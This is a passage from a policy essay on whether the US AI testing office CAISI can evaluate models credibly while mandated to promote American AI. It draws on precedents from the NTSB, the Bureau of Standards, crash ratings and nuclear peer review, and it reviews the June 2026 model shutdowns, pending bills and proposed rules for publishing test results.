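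The five members gave the committee different accounts of that warning. The chairman, John Reed, thought it concerned only whether the annual report should discuss the board's place in the department, and said the official later told him to ignore the threat. William Haley remembered Reed also passing on advice not to criticize the FAA publicly. Isabel Burgess wrote that Reed had not used the word "discipline" with her. Burgess and Haley both denied that anyone had tried to influence their decisions on accident reports. They had a reason to deny it, since admitting to pressure would have cast doubt on their own work.

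Congress therefore separated the board without proof that anyone had doctored a report. The Senate Committee on Commerce thought the board's work as a watchdog would be "fatally compromised" if an administration could get it to tone down its findings. The committee also thought that appearing independent mattered as much as being independent. The board had made much the same argument in its 1971 annual report, saying that people would doubt its findings if they thought it answered to the department. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reason Congress gave in 1974, that no federal agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

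That reasoning supports the critics' claim that a body whose only power is its findings needs those findings protected. It supports their complaint about promotion less directly. The FAA had a promotion mandate at the time, but its officials asked for changes to a report that blamed the FAA, and the committee did not accuse them of trying to promote air travel. The board's difficulty was having to judge its own department and its political superiors. The case therefore supports blaming political control for CAISI's troubles at least as well as it supports blaming the mandate.

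The board still relied on industry after it became independent. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes its heavy use of experts from transport companies that have a stake in an investigation's outcome. Some critics wanted the board to use government laboratories and universities instead. But the board's example shows that a safety body can work closely with companies without a mandate to promote them.

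### How much the advice achieves

By August 2024, recipients had carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had closed, a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. In 2025, the board closed 67 recommendations after acceptable responses and 9 after unacceptable ones, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

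One NTSB success followed the crash of a seaplane near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022, which killed all ten people on board. Investigators found that a nut in the mechanism that adjusts the plane's tail had worked loose in flight because a lock ring was missing. As the NTSB recommended, the manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring at every repair and warned operators about unapproved parts that could make the mechanism harder to assemble. The NTSB closed the recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

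The 82% figure somewhat overstates the board's success, because recommendations that stay open for years don't lower it. Results also differ between recipients. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's analysis, which found that the federal railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

People can die when safety advice is ignored. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board named the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on avoiding collisions as a contributing factor, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The board made 50 new recommendations. Six months later its chair was still calling for all of them to be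 carried out (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

The board does have one advantage over CAISI, because the Transportation Secretary has to answer its recommendations, while nobody has to answer a CAISI finding. The Senate committee's 1974 bill called for a formal written reply within 60 days, and current law allows 90. The Secretary may reject a recommendation but has to do so on the record.

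### A battery additive and a Commerce Secretary

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has fought over a product test before. In 1948, when NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards and was already part of the Commerce Department, a Californian businessman named Jess Ritchie began pressing it to test AD-X2, an additive that he said would revive failing car batteries. The bureau thought the additive's ingredients, mainly Epsom salts and Glauber's salts, were useless, and refused for as long as it could. More than 20 senators eventually took an interest. When the bureau tested AD-X2, it found no benefit.

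The Eisenhower administration took office in 1953 after promising to reduce government interference in small businesses. Its Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, asked the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign, and Astin did so at once. Weeks complained to a Senate committee that the bureau's scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place", according to History Today's *AD-X2*. He meant that the scientists should have given some weight to customers' satisfaction.

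According to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, the columnist Drew Pearson attacked the firing in some 300 newspapers, scientific societies protested, and nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. The bureau's outside advisory committee demanded that Weeks take Astin back while it considered the bureau's future. That August, five months after forcing him out, Weeks announced that Astin would stay.

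The bureau had no promotion mandate, so a Secretary who wanted to help business evidently didn't need one to punish an unwelcome finding. But the case also suggests that written duties might matter, because Astin's defenders could argue that Weeks was violating the bureau's purpose of unbiased measurement. A CAISI director in Astin's position would have a weaker defence, because the Secretary could point to an official duty to advance American AI.

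The protest worked partly because people knew what the bureau had found and could buy the additive and test it themselves. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did, and its testers at first reported that AD-X2 helped certain batteries, but an MIT spokesman later denied that conclusion before Congress. If the bureau had tested an unreleased product and kept the result secret, Weeks could probably have removed Astin with much less trouble.

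### Dietary advice from a department that sells food

The Agriculture Department combines promotion and advice much as CAISI does. It helps farmers sell their products and gives Americans dietary advice that nobody has to follow. In 1991 it was about to publish the Eating Right Pyramid, a diagram that gave meat and dairy products much less space than grains, fruit and vegetables. After meat and dairy producers objected, the department withdrew the diagram, saying it needed more testing. It released a very similar one a year later, after spending about $855,000 on further research. Marion Nestle, a nutrition scientist, treats the episode as a case of industry pressure in her book *Food Politics* (2002).

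The producers mainly objected to the framing, since the department had already been giving similar advice in words. That fits the critics' account of where a promotion mandate does harm. But the delay followed lobbying, so the case doesn't show how much of it was due to the mandate and how much to the companies. The case also ended fairly well. Newspapers had reported the withdrawal, so the department would have found it embarrassing to abandon the diagram or change it much.

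### Crash tests that anyone could read

Published ratings can change an industry's products even when they carry no penalty. In 1979 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results. Its binding standard required a test at only 30 miles per hour, so a manufacturer could do badly in the faster test and still sell the car. The agency later turned the results into star ratings, which have appeared on new cars' window stickers since 2007.

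Charles Kahane, a researcher at the agency, checked in 1994 whether cars with better ratings were safer in real crashes. He looked at head-on collisions between two cars of similar weight whose drivers both wore seat belts. The driver of a car with a good score was 20–25% less likely to die than the driver of a car with a poor one. Scores also improved steadily between the 1979 and 1991 models, and belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20–25% over the same period.

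Publishing the scores probably accounts for some of the improvement, because manufacturers did better on a test they had no legal duty to pass. The size of the effect is uncertain because binding rules on seat belts and airbags were changing car design at the same time, and manufacturers knew that the agency publishing the scores could also tighten its standards.

The agency can buy the cars it tests, so a carmaker can't avoid a bad rating by withholding its product. A carmaker that could keep its worst cars out of the programme would have had much less reason to improve them. CAISI can likewise get open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, but not unreleased ones.

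### Secret ratings at nuclear plants

The best precedent for the defenders of partnership is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities set it up in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and they pay for it. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings and the reports behind them from the public.

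The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why utilities take these private ratings seriously. Another bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company has a stake in how well the others run their reactors. Once a year the institute gathers the chief executives and reveals how the plants have scored, which humiliates those near the bottom. The utilities' jointly owned insurer also requires membership of the institute and charges higher premiums for plants with poor ratings.

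The rest of the pressure comes from the NRC, which can shut a plant and whose staff may read the institute's reports. After Three Mile Island, it also tightened operators' training and testing and stationed at least two of its inspectors at each site, according to the NRC history.

Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much the institute relied on the regulator. The institute had warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor performance for years, but the company did too little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management. Peer pressure helped force out the company's leaders, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

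American reactors ran better after 1979. In 1980 the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from about 56% to about 88% of the maximum possible. The institute plausibly contributed by spreading good practice between companies that might otherwise have kept it to themselves. But the NRC's new rules, longer experience and, in the 1990s, competition in electricity markets also gave operators reasons or means to improve. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes, partly because the institute's ratings are secret.

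The institute's private inspectors also missed one of the most serious problems of the period, as did the NRC's inspectors. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

The institute's secrecy has legal support. A campaign group asked the NRC for some of the institute's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. The court held that commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't normally release it. Developers could make a similar argument about material they give CAISI, though the argument would be harder to extend to conclusions that CAISI's own staff reached.

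For CAISI, the nuclear case supports confidential feedback but not a promotion mandate. The nuclear institute's evaluators look for faults in plants, and a flattering rating would leave every other utility exposed to the consequences of an accident. AI developers also have some reason to fear a disaster at a competitor. But they compete for customers far more directly than nuclear utilities did in the 1980s, when most had a local monopoly, so they are less likely to share what they learn. CAISI's private findings also don't set anyone's insurance premium, and no regulator has standing power to shut down a model because of them.

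### Why AI testing is a harder case

A major plane crash is public before the investigation starts, so journalists and the victims' families would want to know why if the NTSB never reported on it. The U.S. Code requires the government to publish the results of some marine investigations. A testing body, however, can test an AI model without outsiders knowing, which lets it suppress a finding unnoticed. Independence from political superiors would therefore protect the public less at CAISI than at the NTSB, unless CAISI also had to disclose which models it had tested.

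The NTSB can subpoena evidence, so it can blame Boeing or the FAA in one report and still get their records for the next. Its freedom to criticise is therefore poor evidence that a tester with only voluntary access could be equally blunt. The experience of METR and UK AISI is more relevant here, though much shorter.

Crash investigators and nuclear engineers also have better measures than AI testers. Kahane could compare crash scores with deaths, and nuclear engineers could count unplanned shutdowns. AI testers mostly can't check their predictions this way, because the disasters they worry about most haven't happened. A model that scores well on a biology test may or may not help someone make a weapon. That uncertainty leaves more room for a promotion mandate to affect how testers word their findings. It also leaves more room for honest disagreement, which makes bias harder to prove.

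The NTSB also usually needs several years to close a recommendation, which is tolerable for an aircraft that flies for decades, but a leading AI model may have a successor within months. If CAISI published advice about one model and waited three years for a reply, the developer would have stopped selling the model long before then. The private channel that defenders of partnership want to protect has an advantage here, because advice about a particular model has to reach the developer before release or soon afterwards.

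The NTSB gives useful advice without enforcement power, and its history is a reason for critics of CAISI's promotion mandate to act before they can prove that anyone has altered a finding. But officials tried to interfere with the work of both the NTSB and the old Bureau of Standards, and neither agency had a promotion mandate at the time. Removing CAISI's mandate would still leave it exposed to the same kind of pressure.

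## What changes if findings can stop a release

CAISI has no enforcement power, but other officials can restrict a model. In June 2026 the American government forced two leading AI models offline, one of them for 18 days. Officials making such decisions need evidence about what a model can do. If they came to rely on CAISI's findings, a biased finding would do more harm, and developers would have more reason to want one.

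### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Five senators set out these dates in a letter of 3 August (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

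OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after discussions with the administration. The senators mention no formal order. A competitor had just lost two products for two weeks, so a request may have been enough.

According to Transformer, the people fighting over the Anthropic decision included Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department signed the order, apparently mattered less. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, kept pushing for demands friendlier to industry. Transformer also cites Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was not on the list. He held technical meetings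 with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

Transformer concluded that CAISI's tests, run days before the models went offline, seem to have had little influence. That is plausible, but the evidence mostly shows who took part in the argument. Officials can use a test result without inviting the tester to take part, and CAISI's results are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with the decision.

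The official reason for the order also suggests that findings can have force. The department did not disclose its security concern at first, and the senators say that later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. They don't say who made the finding, but a test result of the kind CAISI produces apparently led to the worldwide shutdown of two models. There was no published rule for which results should have that effect. The senators asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or an unacceptably dangerous capability. They also asked what part CAISI played in such decisions, which suggests that its role was unclear to them.

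### How a finding gets its force

Officials can act on a finding by imposing export controls or by less dramatic means, such as changing what the government buys. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new Commerce Department laboratory whose evaluations would help decide which models need export controls and what federal agencies should buy. A developer could then lose its government customers after a bad result, even if no one banned the model.

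Courts could also give findings force. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients that the voluntary reviews in the June executive order could become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect from a reasonable company. A judge hearing a claim for damages might then ask why a developer skipped the review or released the model after a poor result. Private buyers could ask the same questions before signing a contract.

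The more likely officials are to act on an adverse CAISI finding, the more a developer gains from getting it softened and the more the public loses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blocked release would cost the developer $500 million and that releasing the model would do $2 billion of damage on average. If there is a 2% chance that officials will act on the finding, softening it is worth $10 million to the developer and costs the public $40 million. At 60%, those figures rise to $300 million and $1.2 billion.

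With a fixed cut-off, a small distortion in scores would matter most for models near it. Suppose officials block any model that scores 70 or more on a test of dangerous abilities, and testers with orders to promote American AI score American models three points too low. A model that should score 50 gets 47, and could be released either way. A model that should score 72 gets 69, and its developer can release it when it should have been blocked. A three-point difference could easily be mistaken for measurement error, and developers with models near the cut-off would have the most to gain from it.

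Findings that can stop a release also get more scrutiny, which should make testers more careful to some extent. A developer whose model the government blocks will check the tester's methods line by line and may take the tester to court. But that scrutiny catches only findings that are too harsh. When a finding about an unreleased model is too mild, the developer has no reason to complain, and the people who might complain have no access to the model.

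Developers already argue about how much findings should count. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, making its own case separately from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

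The draft would have made an adverse finding much less dangerous to a developer, even if nobody changed the finding's wording. Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, because the government had shut down its models four months earlier without publishing a standard. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

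### Six proposals and what they would change

None of the main proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The table shows where each proposal stands as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Mandate | Who tests, and where | Publication | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
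| AI Security and Innovation Act | Through House committee, not passed | Keeps a duty to ensure American leadership | CAISI, still in NIST | Optional | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | No change described | Licensed private auditors; CAISI leaves NIST but stays in Commerce | Developers publish risk reports | Auditors' advice not binding |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by one of its two original sponsors | No change described | Private verifiers, under a new Commerce regulator | Developers' reports, in the July version | Yes |
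| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | No change described | Private verifiers, under a new Commerce regulator | No rule for testers' reports described | Yes, with approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | No change described | Government evaluators inside companies, under a new Commerce regulator | Incident reports and more disclosure by developers | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |
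| Independent assessors (Federation of American Scientists) | Think-tank proposal | No change | Research centres that work for the Defense Department | Public criteria for early access to models | None added |

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none in June, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill approved by a committee had reached the House floor. As introduced, the bill assigns CAISI three activities: measuring risks, helping companies and agencies share information about them, and ensuring continued American leadership in AI. It leaves out Lutnick's orders to oppose foreign regulation and dominate international standards, though it doesn't stop a Secretary from issuing them separately. It also requires CAISI to evaluate both American models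 and foreign adversaries' models. CAISI could comply and still publish only its evaluations of adversaries' models, because the director "may" release any evaluation as he or she sees fit.

The bill's confidentiality clause could matter more than its statement of purpose. According to the House Science Committee's text, CAISI may not publish information that a developer has shared unless the developer consents, and no government may use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. It is unclear whether "information" includes CAISI's own results from testing a model that the developer supplied. If it does, developers could block CAISI's reports on unreleased models, and officials would have trouble using those results to restrict a release. The clause would protect CAISI's access to models by limiting the consequences of its findings.

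The bill would strengthen the office in other ways. The White House would have to include the director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Either provision might have given Fall a larger role in June. But the bill sets no term of office for the director and no limits on firing the director, and it would expire after five years. The original text allows but does not require a study of moving CAISI elsewhere in Commerce.

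Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their Great American AI Act in June, two days after the executive order. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal 2027–2029, FedScoop reported, and have the office certify private auditors, called independent verification organizations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would require large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to hire one of these auditors. Developers could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats disliked the draft's broad override of state AI laws, which made it very unlikely to pass in this Congress, so the sponsors began putting forward parts of it separately.

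The FRONTIER Act is the most important of those parts. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Only the largest developers, roughly five according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, would need continuous checks by a licensed verifier.

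Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the bill Senate negotiators were drafting in September would have paired a power to block models with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

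The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve each advanced model before its release, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalize what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, with government evaluators working inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Celeste Maloy, the bill's one Republican backer, said it brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

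Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force, acting without Congress, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Who should do the testing

Government testers and private verifiers raise different conflicts of interest. A developer hires its verifier, so the verifier has a commercial reason to be lenient even without a promotion mandate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said of Anthropic's draft that self-certified auditors would inevitably compete to offer the least bothersome audits. Licensing should limit that, but if Commerce issues the licences, a department with a mission to promote growth decides how strict verifiers have to be.

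The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress shouldn't just pay CAISI to run the tests, because they don't exist yet and competing verifiers would invent them faster. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an OpenAI proposal, argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, since there are only about five leading developers. But any requirement that depends on CAISI would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

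The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) offers a third arrangement. It objects that the June order has the NSA's director both help set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres are private or university-run organisations that work almost entirely for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

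This plan would protect the assessors from developers better than from the government, since the Defense Department pays them. It would also leave CAISI's mandate unchanged. Under the federation's older plan for a Commerce laboratory, the same laboratory would test models for security problems and supply expertise for promoting American AI exports. So support for outside assessors does not always come from a belief that promotion corrupts testing.

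### Four rules for publication

None of the six proposals, as their sponsors and reporters describe them, sets a timetable for publishing the testers' own reports. Obernolte and Trahan would have private verifiers report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner article, but those reports need not become public. The bills' disclosure rules mostly apply to developers. A testing body without enforcement power depends on its reports more than a regulator does, and rules about publication could limit the damage from a promotion mandate even if the mandate remains.

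A fixed schedule would settle whether and when to publish. For example, CAISI might have to publish its report within 90 days of a model's public release. The deadline should run from an event that CAISI's superiors don't control, or they could delay a report by declaring the evaluation unfinished. Developers would still get time for repairs, and nobody could withhold a bad result until after a stock offering. A schedule would also have made the June 2026 halt easier to confirm, because anyone could have noticed a missed deadline.

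Testers could also declare in advance their benchmarks, comparison models, number of attempts and the result that would count as worrying. An official who had seen the scores could no longer pick the American rival that compares best, or raise the standard of proof because the tested model is American. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro beforehand, but readers can't verify this. It could prove such a claim by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the test plan before testing, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document. The plan could stay secret until the report came out, so developers couldn't train their models for the test.

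Advance plans shouldn't stop testers from investigating unexpected findings. CAISI's team discovered how serious the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent were only when it combined them with another attack, a step that no plan was likely to have listed. Medical researchers report unplanned analyses separately, and AI testers could do the same.

The third rule would require CAISI to give notice whenever it withheld a report and to state the general reason, such as national security. This would make it harder to pretend that there was nothing to publish. The rule would work best if an inspector with security clearance could read a sample of the withheld reports. In the earlier example, security rules blocked 40 of 100 findings, but a promotional tester withheld 58 reports, 18 of them without a security justification. An inspector who read ten of the 58 at random would have about a 98% chance of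 finding at least one of the 18.

The notice itself could hurt a developer, because customers would reasonably worry about any model on the list. CAISI could publish only a total for each quarter, but then readers couldn't tell which model to worry about. A compromise would be to give the names to Congress immediately and to the public after a year.

The fourth rule covers the developer's review before publication. A company may have a good reason to remove a trade secret or the details of a working attack, but not to soften a conclusion. CAISI could give the company two weeks to object on those two grounds, make the final decision itself, and state in the report what it removed and whether any conclusion depended on it. METR's experience suggests that "trade secret" needs a narrow definition, since Anthropic's confidentiality cuts removed most of METR's best evidence in November. The July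 FRONTIER Act is looser about developers' own reports, allowing redactions for trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

These rules would do little to determine which models CAISI tests. For that, CAISI would need a selection rule, such as running the same basic tests on every model above a certain capability, wherever the developer is based. The rules also wouldn't stop a Secretary from issuing a boastful press release, though CAISI could publish its scientists' own summary first. And because the rules would be agency policy, a Secretary could quickly drop all four unless Congress put them into law or CAISI wrote them into its agreements with developers.

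### Access, influence and the licensing conflict

Defenders of the partnership with industry fairly object that a developer may respond to strict publication rules by withholding its next model. Allowing time for repairs would reduce that risk, except when the developer can't fix a danger quickly. But Anthropic let METR disclose its redactions, so at least one leading developer can evidently accept that part of the fourth rule.

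Moving CAISI out of Commerce could reduce its influence as well as its access. Commerce runs the export controls that took Mythos and Fable offline, so a tester in the Energy Department would be further from the officials who can act. The events of June only weakly support this worry, because CAISI was in Commerce then and still seems to have had little say. A guaranteed place in White House discussions would probably help CAISI more than being in Commerce does.

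People who want enforcement power answer that the access problem comes entirely from relying on consent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent evaluations. If the law required developers to hand over models, CAISI could publish a harsh report without worrying about losing access to the next model.

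A legal duty would give testers access to the model, and probably to a version without safeguards, but it would do less to secure the other help that developers now provide voluntarily. Congress can order engineers to answer questions, but testers don't always know what to ask, and a company that fears a blocked release has a reason to volunteer nothing. The embedded evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would help, because people working inside a company can find problems that nobody has reported.

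Compulsory testing with a power to block would recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting nuclear power and licensing it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a leading American model. The Secretary would also oversee CAISI, which would still have orders to secure American dominance of AI standards unless its mandate changed. Government approval would also help sell the model abroad, which gives a department that promotes exports another reason to grant it. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of the three December bills that would remove CAISI's promotional duties.

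A Secretary with this power could also be too harsh. The five senators complained that the June restrictions were opaque and unpredictable, and might push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. Without clear standards for blocking models, an administration could use the power to punish companies it dislikes, which is a different danger from favouring the whole American industry.

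Congress could reduce both risks by separating the finding from the decision. CAISI would publish its result, or give it to Congress if it was secret, and another official would decide what to do. An official who allowed the release of a model that CAISI had found dangerous, or blocked one that it had not, would have to give reasons by a deadline, much as the Transportation Secretary has to answer crash investigators. This would show whether the testers or their superiors had been lenient, though it would not ensure that the decision was right. It would also give CAISI more influence than it had in June without making it a licensing agency.

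The timing in the SAFE AI Act makes this more urgent because the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a release much as it did in June, with a clearer legal basis but without most of the new testing regime.
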